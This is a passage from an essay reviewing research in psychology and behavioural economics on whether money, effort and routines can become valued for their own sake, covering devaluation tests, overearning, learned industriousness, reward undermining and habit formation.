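Few of these facts are about wanting money. Misremembering the size of a coin is a matter of perception or memory. Money illusion is a mistake about how much a sum will buy, which people could make even if they valued money only as a tool. The awkwardness of cash presents suggests that people care about what a gift expresses. In a commentary published with the article, the psychologist David Booth argues that a giver who resorts to cash shows a lack of empathy, because people expect a present to suit the recipient.

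More relevant evidence comes from a brain-imaging study in which the prospect of immediate money activated areas associated with immediate reward, even though the money came as tokens for an online bookshop whose books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley regard this as the opposite of what the tool theory predicts. But a cached value would have the same effect, since the brain would respond to the token without working out when the book will come. The experiments with rats left open whether a cached value makes something an end.

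### Objections to the drug theory

The philosophers Don Ross and David Spurrett object that the distinction between tools and drugs fits almost anything. Sex would count as a drug, since most human sex does not lead to children. A drink in a bar would count as a tool if it led to a family. They add that true misers, who hoard money for its own sake rather than for status or security, are extremely rare. Lea and Webley accept in their reply that misers are unusual. Ross and Spurrett also deny that problem gamblers value money for itself, because they think gambling is the drug and money is a tool for getting it.

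Other critics accept that people want money for more than what it buys, but suggest different reasons. Booth thinks that hoarding is a likelier origin than trade or play, since many animals store far more food than they need and laboratory rats even hoard blocks of wood. Siegfried Dewitte suggests that people want independence. Money protects them from relying on others, so they may want more of it even when they cannot spend what they have. On Dewitte's account, though, money is still a means to independence, or at most a part of it, and savings may serve that purpose even if they are never spent.

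George Ainslie has perhaps the most plausible account of why money matters beyond what it buys. He argues that money is exciting to win because it is hard to get and everyone else wants it too. Several of his acquaintances admitted that they were tempted to drive uneconomically far for cheaper petrol, just for the sensation of winning. Ainslie also observes that an income can lose its emotional appeal once it becomes predictable, although it buys as much as before. Since the predictable income is just as much money, people seem to want the sensation of winning it rather than money for its own sake.

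In a commentary, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace used the drug theory to predict that people should overvalue air miles, because miles keep much of the appeal of money but buy far fewer things. Testing this requires a standard for what a medium of exchange is worth as a means. Spiller and Ariely (2018), in *How Does the Perceived Value of a Medium of Exchange Depend on Its Set of Possible Uses?*, define this worth as the difference between the best a person can expect to get with the medium and the best she can expect without it. If the best use of a $10 gift card is a $10 book that she would not otherwise have bought, the card is worth as much to her as the book, minus any trouble in using it.

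By that standard, people seem to overvalue air miles. In a British study, they were willing to pay about £23 for 100 miles that were apparently worth £7 to £12. In New Zealand, the median person would pay NZ$50 for 1,000 points that cost NZ$12.50 by one estimate and NZ$3.61 by another. Members of frequent-flyer schemes offered more than non-members, whose median was NZ$20.

However, a high price is evidence that a buyer wants points for their own sake only if she knows what they can get her. Someone who wrongly believes that 1,000 points will take her a long way towards a free flight will overpay for them purely as a means. Some members may also have been just short of a free flight, in which case a few more points were worth more to them.

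An experiment with smokers shows that people can lose sight of what money is for. Markman and colleagues sold raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs to German students who smoked. Some could win three cartons of cigarettes, and others could win roughly their price in cash. Students who had just smoked bought tickets for the cash at a reasonable rate, but students who were craving a cigarette after a long lecture rarely did. The cash would have bought the cigarettes, so a student who thought of it as a tool should have found it as attractive as the cigarettes. Markman and colleagues take this as evidence for the drug theory. But the craving made the students want money less, which doesn't suggest that they wanted it for its own sake.

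### Skinner's generalised reinforcer

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner used conditioning to explain why people work for money. An ordinary conditioned reinforcer gets its power from being paired with one reward, such as food. Skinner argued that something paired with many different rewards would become a generalised reinforcer, which works even when the animal has had enough of one of them. This would explain why people still work for money after a large meal.

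The experimental support for this idea is weak. According to Lea and Webley, almost all token experiments paired the token with a single reward, and the animals wanted the token less when they wanted the reward less. Researchers have found it very difficult to link one token to several rewards. Human patients do work for tokens exchangeable for privileges, but they may do so because they already understand money. The rats that worked for a cue after its sugar had been spoiled are better evidence that a reinforcer can keep its effect after its reward loses value, but that cue had only ever signalled sugar.

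Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino defend a conditioning account, which they think makes the drug theory unnecessary. They argue that things that no longer lead to a reward usually soon lose their power. Their commentary includes a 1923 photograph of a German woman using worthless banknotes as kindling.

Even if Skinner was right about how people behave, they would behave the same way if money were only a very useful means. Suppose Alice has a single banknote and no other money. She can use it to buy a meal worth 10 to her, a scarf worth 9 or a concert ticket worth 8. The note is worth 10 by Spiller and Ariely's definition. After a large lunch, the meal is worth nothing to her, but the note is still worth 9 because she can buy the scarf. Removing one use of money barely changes its value as a means, so a devaluation test has to remove all of its uses.

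### Working for points

Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a token that buys very little. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied tokens, such as points, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort and can trade for something they want.

AcaWiki's *Medium maximization* summarises one of the experiments, in which students chose between two tasks. The first took six minutes and earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream, and the second took seven minutes and earned a gallon of pistachio. Vanilla is generally more popular, and about three quarters chose the six-minute task.

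A second group had the same choice with points added. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. The points had no other use, yet more than half of these students chose the longer task and traded their points for pistachio. Three other experiments in the paper found similar effects.

Hsee and colleagues explain such results by three illusions. The ice cream experiment illustrates the illusion of advantage, because 100 points looks much better than 60 even if pistachio is no better than vanilla. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty. Suppose a task always earns ten points, but the points only buy a ticket in a prize draw. The worker may feel sure of a reward when only the points are guaranteed. The third is an illusion of linearity. If each extra hour of work earns another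 ten points, the hours seem equally worthwhile, even if the tenth reward will give her much less pleasure than the first.

All three illusions are mistakes about what the medium leads to. The students did not hoard their points or ask to keep them, and nothing suggests they would have wanted points that bought nothing. Some may have reasoned that pistachio must be better ice cream because it required more points. The experiment shows that a medium can distort people's choices within minutes, long before it has had time to become an end.

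### Earning more than one can use

Earning money that one will never spend is a more promising sign of an acquired end. But people have many good reasons to earn more than they need today. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) therefore designed a task that removes most of these reasons.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers sat at a computer and listened to pleasant piano music. They could earn chocolates by pressing a key that interrupted the music with an unpleasant noise, like someone sawing wood. High earners got one chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

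High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. At 20 noises per chocolate, the 6.4 they left behind took 128 noises to earn. Low earners earned only 2.5 chocolates on average. That is roughly 214 noises for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, a small difference given that high earners got six times as much chocolate per noise. A separate group of people, who only read about the experiment, thought that about four chocolates would be best, which suggests that the high earners didn't eat less than they wanted.

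Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired instead of until they have enough. Two further experiments help show whether the volunteers had come to want earning itself or had just stopped thinking about what it was for.

In the first experiment, volunteers worked to earn jokes, and the computer then showed them all their jokes within three minutes. The more jokes they earned, the less time they had to read each one, and the best number was about 6.6. Volunteers who just started working earned 11.3 jokes. Those who first thought about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

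The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes the second experiment, in which volunteers had to listen to a noise 10 times to earn each chocolate. When some volunteers reached 12 chocolates, the computer told them they could earn no more, though they could still listen to the noise. They worked less than volunteers without a limit and rated themselves happier.

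The joke experiment is better evidence of inattention than the earnings cap. If volunteers had wanted to collect jokes for their own sake, thinking about how many they wanted should not have reduced the number almost exactly to what they could enjoy. The earnings cap shows that volunteers did not enjoy making the noise, since they mostly stopped once it earned nothing. Volunteers with a cap were also happier, but this is harder to interpret, because people can want something that does not make them happy, and reaching a limit may have felt like finishing the job.

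The volunteers may also have been trying to do well in the study, as some people do in devaluation experiments with snacks. They had only a short session to acquire a new end, whereas a miser has decades. The experiments show that people can overearn without wanting money for itself, so overearning is weaker evidence of an acquired end. But they don't show that lifelong savers keep accumulating money merely because they are inattentive.

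Hsee's group ran both the points and the chocolate experiments, and no independent team seems to have directly replicated either. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the results might apply to ordinary work, but said this was only a possibility and hoped others would test it in the field.

### Savers, lottery winners and athletes

Outside the laboratory, people often seem to keep earning after they have enough. Chicago Booth Review notes that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. But people bought far more in 2012 than in 1950, and they may have worked for the extra goods.

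Many retirees spend their savings more slowly than they could, and some go on adding to them. They may still want the money for what it can do, even if they seem to want it for its own sake. A retiree may want to leave something to her children. She also does not know how long she will live or whether she will need years of nursing care, and savings protect her against those risks even if she never spends them, just as fire insurance protects someone whose house never burns down.

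A more revealing case would be a retiree with a guaranteed income for life, good insurance for her care and nobody she wants to leave money to. If she still could not bring herself to spend her savings on things she would enjoy, precaution and bequests would be poor explanations, though fear might still be a good one. Kemp and Grace point out that dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to avoid a shock keep jumping long after the shocks have stopped. Someone who was once poor may likewise keep saving after the danger has passed, and Allport's miser fits this description well.

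Lottery winners who keep their jobs are an even less direct test. A large win makes wages less important, so staying at work is some evidence that a winner wanted more from the job than the pay. She may like the work, her colleagues or having somewhere to go in the morning. If the prize was modest, she may still need the wages. Neither explanation suggests that she wants money for its own sake. If she kept haggling over her salary, that would be stronger evidence that she does.

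Professional athletes who already earn millions still haggle over pay. The anthropologist Kevin Kniffin thinks they are arguing about status, because everyone can see what their rivals earn. Kniffin also cites Robert Frank, who found that the best performers in close-knit workplaces tend to earn less than their performance would predict. Frank's explanation is that they accept lower pay in exchange for higher standing among their colleagues. If so, people will give up money for status, and at least some of the desire for a high salary is a desire for status.

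### What would a clean test look like?

The collapse of a currency is something like a devaluation test. Lea and Webley acknowledge that people then lose interest in the currency very quickly, as the tool theory predicts, although some anecdotes describe people keeping worthless notes. They also stress that people in high-inflation countries remain eager for dollars, and infer that the appeal of money in general survives. But dollars still buy things, so their appeal is not evidence against the tool theory.

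Testing people on worthless notes has a deeper problem. A miser may love being rich, and the notes no longer make him rich, so he could burn them without regret and still want wealth for its own sake. A fair test needs money that can still buy things and a person who has no use for anything it buys. The chocolate experiment did something similar, since the leftover chocolates were still good but the volunteers had eaten their fill.

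Researchers could run such a test with a small shop. For several weeks, volunteers would earn credits and spend them on snacks, films and other treats, which would give them time to start valuing the credits for their own sake. On the last day, the shop would stay open, but each volunteer would first receive everything she wanted from it. She could not sell or give away her credits, nobody else would see her balance, and the credits would expire that evening. These rules would leave her no reason to want credits as a precaution or a bequest, and little reason to want them for status.

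The researchers would then offer her credits for a new and slightly unpleasant task, so that habit couldn't explain her effort. They would also have to check that she understood the rules and didn't expect to buy anything more. Another group would do the same task for points that had never bought anything, to show how much people work because they are bored, want to please the researchers or like seeing a number go up.

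If volunteers worked harder for the old credits than for the points, the researchers would ask them to consider whether they had any use for more credits, and then offer the task again. Volunteers who had lost track of what the credits were for should stop. If others still gave up time to get credits they knew were useless to them, that would be good evidence that a means had become an end. The researchers could also test Skinner's idea by giving some volunteers credits that bought only snacks and others credits that bought many kinds of things.

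## Does rewarded effort become rewarding?

Volunteers in this imagined shop might come to want the work as well as the credits. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued in *Learned Industriousness* (1992) that this is a normal result of earning things. Effort feels similar whether a person is pushing a heavy cart or doing hard sums. If reward regularly follows that feeling, he reasoned, the feeling should become a conditioned reinforcer, just as a light does when food regularly follows it. Someone who has often gained from working hard would then find hard work less unpleasant, even at an unfamiliar job.

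The idea that effort can become rewarding seems to conflict with the law of least effort, which holds that people and animals learn to take the easier of two routes to the same reward. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) call it a robust finding that mental effort is unpleasant, and people will even accept a smaller reward to avoid a demanding task. Yet mountaineers value mountains because they are hard to climb. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects many such cases and concludes that effort both takes away value and adds it.

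Many of their cases concern the value of what effort produces. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for identical ready-made furniture, but that doesn't mean they enjoyed assembling it. The same is true of a well-known result with pigeons. In *"Work Ethic" in Pigeons* (2000), Clement, Feltus and colleagues had birds peck a key either once or 20 times before they could choose between two colours, one of which led to food. The birds later preferred the rewarded colour that had followed 20 pecks. *Failure to Replicate the "Work Ethic" Effect in Pigeons* (Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf, 2007) reports six attempts to repeat this, in which the birds were mostly indifferent.

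Inzlicht and colleagues cite similar effects in rats, starlings and locusts, so the effect may be real in some conditions. But the usual explanation is contrast, in which food seems better to an animal that has just had an unpleasant time getting it. That explanation requires effort to be unpleasant, so we can learn little about Eisenberger's theory from the pigeons, whichever experiment is right.

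### Rats, schoolchildren and patients

Eisenberger's own experiments test the theory more directly. In one, rats first earned food by making round trips along a runway. The experimenters then trained some rats to press a heavy lever for food and others to press a light one. When the rats returned to the runway, which no longer delivered food, those that had pressed the heavy lever kept running at a much higher rate. The heavy-lever rats had also made many feeble presses that earned nothing, so the experimenters made each light-lever rat do a matching number of extra presses. The difference was therefore due to the force of the presses, not their number.

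However, experimenters can't tell a rat that the food has stopped for good, so a rat that once had to press hard for food may keep running because it expects persistence to bring food again. In that case, the effort is still a means.

In a similar study, experimenters repeatedly let second and third graders choose between copying nonsense words for a large sum of money and waiting the same length of time for a small sum. Over the next few days, they paid some children for doing well at demanding versions of three other tasks, such as remembering pictures, and paid others for easy versions. When the experimenters offered the original choice again, the children who had done the demanding tasks chose to copy words more often than before, while the other children's choices did not change.

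Eisenberger also describes a study of psychiatric patients with depression. A ward attendant asked them to help with chores, and thanked some after every chore and others only after four or five. Those who had done more chores before being thanked later spent longer sorting cards for a psychologist, although the gain shrank over four sessions.

In both studies, the second task still brought a reward. Suppose the large sum is worth 10 to a child, the small sum is worth 4, and the effort of copying words is worth −7 because it is so tedious. Copying for the large sum is then worth 10 − 7 = 3 overall, so she waits for the small sum instead. If training raises the value of the effort to −5, copying is worth 5 overall and she starts to copy. But she still dislikes the effort itself and would not copy without a reward.

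Eisenberger mostly claims that training makes effort less aversive, and these studies support that. But for people to seek effort as an end, the reward value of effort itself has to rise above zero. To test whether it does, researchers have to stop paying people and make sure they know the payment has stopped.

### Paying people for trying hard

Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, did this with 121 people in a laboratory. For about 15 minutes, they watched letters appear one at a time and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown one, two or three places earlier. The task was harder the further back they had to remember.

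After each block of letters, the volunteers learned how much they had earned. Those in the experimental group earned 1 to 5 cents for the easiest version, 10 to 15 for the middle one and 40 to 60 for the hardest. Within each range, they earned more for greater effort, measured by how much the delay shortened between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the moment blood leaves the heart. This delay shortens when people try hard because the heart contracts more forcefully. Volunteers in the control group received amounts from the same ranges at random.

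Everyone then did 50 addition problems and could choose among five levels of difficulty. The researchers told participants that they would earn nothing more and would not learn how well they had done. To remove any reason to show off, the researchers also told them, falsely, that nobody could see their screens. The experimental group chose an average level of 3.10 and the control group 2.87, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at maths (p = 0.029), but narrowly missed significance without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

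Clay and colleagues then ran five online experiments with 1,457 people in total. They could not measure heartbeats over the internet, so they based the experimental group's pay only on the difficulty of the task. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Online experiment | People | Difference in chosen difficulty | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
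| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| All five combined | 1,457 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Only two of the five were significant alone, but all five effects were in the same direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from 0.12 to 0.33. An effect of 0.22 is small: if we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the experimental group would have chosen harder problems than the other about 56 times out of 100.

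The people who chose harder problems also seem to have worked at them. At each level of difficulty, they got as many sums right as the control group, and in the laboratory, heart measurements indicated that they put in as much effort.

It is less clear what the volunteers had learned. Even in the laboratory, pay depended far more on the difficulty of the task than on the heartbeat: the worst-paid hard block earned eight times as much as the best-paid easy one. Volunteers could have learned to associate difficult tasks with reward without learning to value the effort itself. Clay and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a short-lived bias towards whatever had recently paid well could explain the choices, though they think a habit is unlikely to form so fast.

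The control group also makes the result harder to interpret. Its members earned as much on average for easy blocks as for hard ones, so they could learn that extra effort earned them nothing more. Eisenberger's theory implies that rewarding low effort makes high effort less attractive. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the control group liking effort less, rather than the other group liking it more. A third group that did the letter task without pay would have helped to separate the two explanations.

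### Weaker results, and a smile

Lin, Westbrook and colleagues (2024) used a more demanding comparison in *An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort*, rewarding some people for choosing hard tasks and others for performing well. They found limited evidence of near transfer, meaning that the first group kept choosing harder versions of the same task once the rewards stopped. The evidence for far transfer, to an unrelated task that had never been rewarded, was mixed.

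Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reanalyzed the original data in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*. They reproduced the main results, found only small typographical and rounding errors, and got similar answers when they changed the statistical assumptions. A mistake in the analysis is therefore unlikely to explain the weak findings, but reanalyzing the same data cannot show whether new volunteers would behave the same way.

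Lin's comparison is closer to ordinary life than Clay's, because schools and employers usually reward results and rarely reward people at random. If rewarding effort works only a little better than rewarding results, switching to rewarding effort may do little to make people more industrious.

*Practice what you preach* (Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference in a study of 80 children aged four and five. The researchers told all the children that trying their best was the most important thing. The children then searched pictures for hidden objects. Half earned stickers for the time they spent trying, and half for the number of objects they found. Afterwards, each child got a puzzle box that was secretly glued shut, with no stickers on offer. The children who had earned stickers for trying kept at the box longer before giving up (p = 0.01).

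But children ended both games by ringing a bell, and those in the first group had earned their stickers by not ringing it. They may have learned to hold off ringing the bell, and done the same with the box, without coming to value effort. That group also searched longer in the first picture game, before repetition could have linked effort with stickers. Wang and colleagues were studying what happens when adults praise effort but reward success, and their results fit that explanation at least as well as they fit conditioning.

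None of these experiments shows whether effort became pleasant. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of pleasure in people's faces. 194 volunteers did a version of Clay's letter task in which the experimental group earned one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which their heart's delay shortened. Each member of the control group received the same amounts as someone in the experimental group, but in random order. This design is cleaner than Clay's because pay no longer depended directly on difficulty. All the volunteers then solved easy and hard sums without pay, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

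After hard sums, activity in the smiling muscle was about 12 percentage points higher in the experimental group than in the control group, measured as a percentage of its level at the start of each problem. The groups did not differ in smiling-muscle activity before or during the sums, or in frowning-muscle activity at any point. They also did not differ in their ratings of how much they wanted to do the sums or how much they had liked them.

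People may smile after a hard sum because they are glad it is over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this, noting that people in the experimental group who smiled more also tended to rate hard sums as more likeable. But the link did not hold reliably from one sum to the next within the same person, so it is weaker evidence that a particular sum gave someone pleasure. The groups are also less comparable because the researchers had to exclude 11 people from the experimental group but only 3 from the control group, mostly due to technical problems.

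Rigoli defines an end by what a person wants, not what she enjoys, so the ratings of wanting matter most for judging whether effort had become an end. They were also the only measure of what these volunteers wanted, because the volunteers could not choose how hard their sums would be. If effort had become an end for them, they should have looked forward to the hard sums a little more than the control group did.

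### When payment makes people lose interest

Whether or not pay can make people like something unpleasant, paying them for something they already enjoy can make them like it less. Psychologists call this the undermining effect.

The best-known demonstration is the drawing experiment mentioned earlier, which Lepper, Greene and Nisbett reported in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They picked nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them an award for drawing, gave others the same award as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, they put the pens out during free play. Children who had drawn for the promised award spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise award.

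The children in the surprise group also drew and then received an award. If pairing an activity with a reward were all that mattered, both the promised and the surprise awards should have made drawing more attractive. Promising the award seems to have reduced interest in drawing. One explanation is that a child who draws to get an award concludes that she draws for awards, so she has no reason to draw when the awards stop. Self-determination theorists say that the promise made drawing feel like something adults were controlling. On the fusion account, interest fell because the promise gave drawing a second purpose.

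Psychologists have argued for decades about how general the effect is. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, except for a small loss when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) objected that this analysis had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and people have little interest in dull tasks for rewards to undermine. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, they combined 128 experiments and measured interest by what people did in their free time afterwards. Rewards for taking part lowered this measure by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for performing well lowered it by 0.28, and praise raised it by 0.33.

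Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* with a new analysis that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased interest in the dull tasks, but reduced interest in the others when people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did.

By this point the two sides agreed about the drawing experiment but still disagreed about rewards for good performance, which Cameron's group found harmless or helpful. Wang and colleagues cite research on both sides in a single sentence, so the disagreement has continued past the original dispute. Eisenberger also took part in the dispute, on Cameron's side.

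Learned industriousness and undermining can both be true, because undermining concerns the rewarded activity, especially if the person already enjoyed it, while learned industriousness concerns effort in general, which most people begin by disliking. Suppose a girl loves the violin and her parents start paying her for every half hour of practice. When they stop, she may play less than she did before they started, because she now thinks of playing as a job. If they had instead paid her only for mastering difficult passages, she might also have learned that hard work is rewarded, and be readier to attempt a difficult maths problem.

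Clay and colleagues make the same distinction, and chose a new task for their test because payment might have undermined interest in the old one. Such a loss of interest would also explain why Lin and colleagues found so little near transfer, since it could have cancelled out a greater taste for effort. But it can't explain why their evidence for far transfer was also mixed, because payment shouldn't have undermined interest in an unrelated task that was never rewarded.

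### From fifteen minutes to a working life

The best estimate of the acquired value of effort is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with people who were paid at random. We know almost nothing about how long it lasts. In Clay's experiments the difference lasted for 50 sums, or about 20 minutes, and if anything grew in the online versions, but nobody retested the volunteers a week later. Eisenberger reports that trained rats kept choosing a heavier lever through 12 test sessions, but that lever delivered two pellets and the lighter one only one, so the rats were still working for food.

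Thirty years in a trade could strengthen the small effect that 15 minutes of training can produce, or reverse it, depending on how often hard work succeeds. Clay and colleagues propose that years of rewarded effort could build a lasting motive to seek challenges, but they also explain why this might not happen. Outside the laboratory, people are mostly rewarded for success, and they fail more often at hard tasks than at easy ones. Many people may therefore learn to expect failure when a task takes effort, and avoid such tasks.

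Long training also changes how much effort a task takes. Audiffren, André and Baumeister (2022), in *Training Willpower*, reviewed 63 meta-analyses and found that training programmes improve performance on tasks that demand concentration or self-control. They propose that training could do this by making effort less taxing, by making it more valuable, or both. We can't tell which from better performance alone. For example, a violinist with decades of practice may play difficult music happily because it has become easier for her.

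People also don't enter demanding trades at random. Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021), in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, repeatedly found that some volunteers deliberately chose the harder of two tasks, though people are generally thought to avoid effort. Psychologists can measure how much someone enjoys thinking hard, a stable trait called need for cognition. If people who already like effort are more likely to take up the violin and keep at it, experienced violinists will like effort more than other people do, even if playing never changed anyone's tastes. To find out whether playing changes tastes, researchers would have to measure beginners' taste for effort and follow them for years, including those who give up.

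Even a strong acquired taste for effort would explain only part of what a craft means to someone. Eisenberger's theory is about a general liking for hard work, so researchers test it by checking whether effort transfers from one task to another. If the violinist valued only effort, she would lose nothing by switching to chess, provided the chess was hard enough. Most violinists would refuse, and many who lost their work to an AI assistant would not feel that difficult puzzles made up for the loss. Experiments on effort in general cannot explain how they came to want to play the violin in particular.

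## Are routines and rituals valued, or only repeated?

Many violinists begin the day with scales. One plays them because she loves the quiet half hour before the telephone rings, and another plays them out of habit. A listener in the next room could not tell the two apart. If an AI assistant switched them both to a quicker warm-up, the second violinist would save time, but the first would lose something she cares about.

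Alice has made vegetable soup every Sunday evening since the days when she ate vegetables only for her health. The routine may have become an end in itself, or she may still follow it for some result, such as a cheap lunch on Monday. It may also be a habit, triggered by being in the kitchen on a Sunday evening, whether or not she wants soup.

### Pressing for food the rat would refuse

Rats that keep pressing a lever for spoiled food after long training are the clearest evidence that behaviour can continue after the desire that produced it has gone. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, points out that such a rat would reject a pellet if offered one. So the rat doesn't want the food. Its pressing doesn't show that it wants to press either, because the sight of the lever may be enough to trigger the pressing.

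Repetition alone does not always turn an action into a habit. In an experiment at Bouton's laboratory, rats could earn food by pressing a lever while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once the food had made them sick. Other procedures produce habits after about 360 rewarded presses.

The difference seems to depend on how predictable the food was. These rats earned food during only half of the tones. Other rats could earn food during every tone, with the same total number of rewards, and they formed a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they know how it will turn out. But when the signal was the lever itself sliding into the cage, rats formed habits even when the food was uncertain.

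If people are similar, we can't tell much about what drives a routine from how long someone has kept it. Alice's soup turns out well every Sunday, so she may well be making it without thinking. An angler who catches nothing half the time may still be fishing to catch fish after forty years.

Habits are also less permanent than they seem. Bouton reviews experiments in which an unexpected reward, or a move to a different cage, made rats sensitive to the food's value again. He concludes that a habit suppresses the older, goal-directed way of acting without erasing it. A holiday or a new kitchen might therefore lead Alice to consider again whether she wants soup.

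### Do people keep pressing too?

For years, the main evidence that training does the same to people came from one experiment, reported in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009). Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn chocolates and corn chips, and a reward became available about every ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and fifteen trained for twelve sessions over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In a three-minute test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group pressed about equally for both.

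De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. Two of their experiments trained people to avoid shocks or loud noises, one used a game with rewards, and two repeated Tricomi's task. In the last experiment, the three-day group pressed 11,407 times on average and the one-day group 2,105 times, yet both groups equally reduced their pressing for the snack they had eaten their fill of. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Practice had apparently made the pressing feel more automatic, but people could still stop when they had a reason to.

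Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty then joined Pool, Gera and colleagues in a larger attempt, a preregistered study of more than 300 people in four laboratories (*Determining the effects of training duration*, 2022). None of the laboratories found a significant effect of longer training. When the researchers combined their results with the earlier ones, people who had trained briefly adjusted to the devaluation by 0.54 standard deviations and people who had trained for longer by 0.41, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.23).

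Pool and colleagues suspect that the task produces habits too readily. Many of their volunteers hardly adjusted even after brief training, which left little for extra training to change. In an exploratory analysis, people under more emotional stress seemed to act out of habit from the start, while calmer people came to do so with practice.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt this. In their version with money, 40 of the 52 people with long training clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 with short training. If practice builds habits, longer training should have made people less likely to adjust. They found no link with stress. They also reanalyzed Pool's data and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen less tended to keep pressing for it. The correlation was only 0.20, but it suggests that some of the supposedly habitual volunteers still wanted the snack.

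Cutting the link between an action and its result also doesn't reveal stronger habits after more practice. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) first gave people a 60% chance of a reward each second if they pressed a key and no chance if they didn't. Later, people had a 90% chance if they held back, so pressing lowered their score. In the first of three experiments, 50 volunteers practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. When the rules changed, they went from pressing in about nine out of every ten seconds to fewer than four, and the extra practice made no difference.

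### Slips that people correct

Training does affect people's responses when they have to act fast. In *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (Michiels, Man and colleagues, 2026), volunteers fed cookies to aliens for points over three days and saw some cookies 3.5 times as often as others. The researchers then made one of the prizes worthless, so people had to choose the other alien to earn anything. They switched more slowly and less accurately when they had practised the old response more.

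In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) let people correct their mistakes. Over either 200 or 600 trials, volunteers learned which keys moved a figure around a small maze. They then learned a second set of rules that swapped two of the keys. In a final test that mixed the two sets, the longer-trained group was more likely to give the old response under the new rules. Most of these errors came in the first second and a half. After two to three seconds, the difference between the groups had mostly disappeared, because people had noticed their mistakes and pressed the right key.

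A correction like this is good evidence that the person never wanted the first response. Someone who drives towards her old office on a Saturday and swears when she notices is acting out of habit. If she notices and keeps driving there, she probably has a reason to go.

These experiments weaken the case for explaining every persistent routine as a habit. Healthy people mostly stop an action when they know it no longer brings a reward, at least after a few days of practice. So if Alice has thought about her soup, knows that the supplement covers her health needs and still makes the soup, she probably wants something from it.

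But laboratories may be poor places to look for habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) argues that people in laboratories train intensively for a few hours in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas everyday habits form over weeks or months in one setting. In its version of the task, people used a smartphone app that they could open at any hour to win rewards, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254. Alice has had years of Sundays in which to form a habit, and she has rarely had a reason to think about soup.

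### What would mark a valued routine?

Persistence doesn't show whether Alice values the routine, so we need to look at how she behaves when something interferes with it. She might miss it, give something up to keep it, refuse another way to get the same result, or defend it after thinking it over. The table shows what to expect for each of four reasons she might make the soup.

| Why Alice makes the soup | Misses it when prevented | Gives something up to keep it | Refuses another way to the same result | Defends it on reflection |
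|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Uneasy at first | No | No, once the new way is familiar | No |
| A means to a cheap lunch | Only if lunch suffers | Up to what the lunch is worth | No | Yes, because of the lunch |
| Compulsion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| An end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without the lunch |

Missing a routine is the weakest of these signs. In *Reflections on Past Behavior*, Verplanken and Orbell (2003) devised a widely used questionnaire for measuring habits, which includes an item on whether a person would feel weird if she did not do the thing. On that scale, Alice's unease on a Sunday without soup would count as evidence of habit. It matters how the feeling develops, because unease at a broken pattern should fade as a new one forms, whereas someone who has lost an end may go on missing it or look for ways to get it back.

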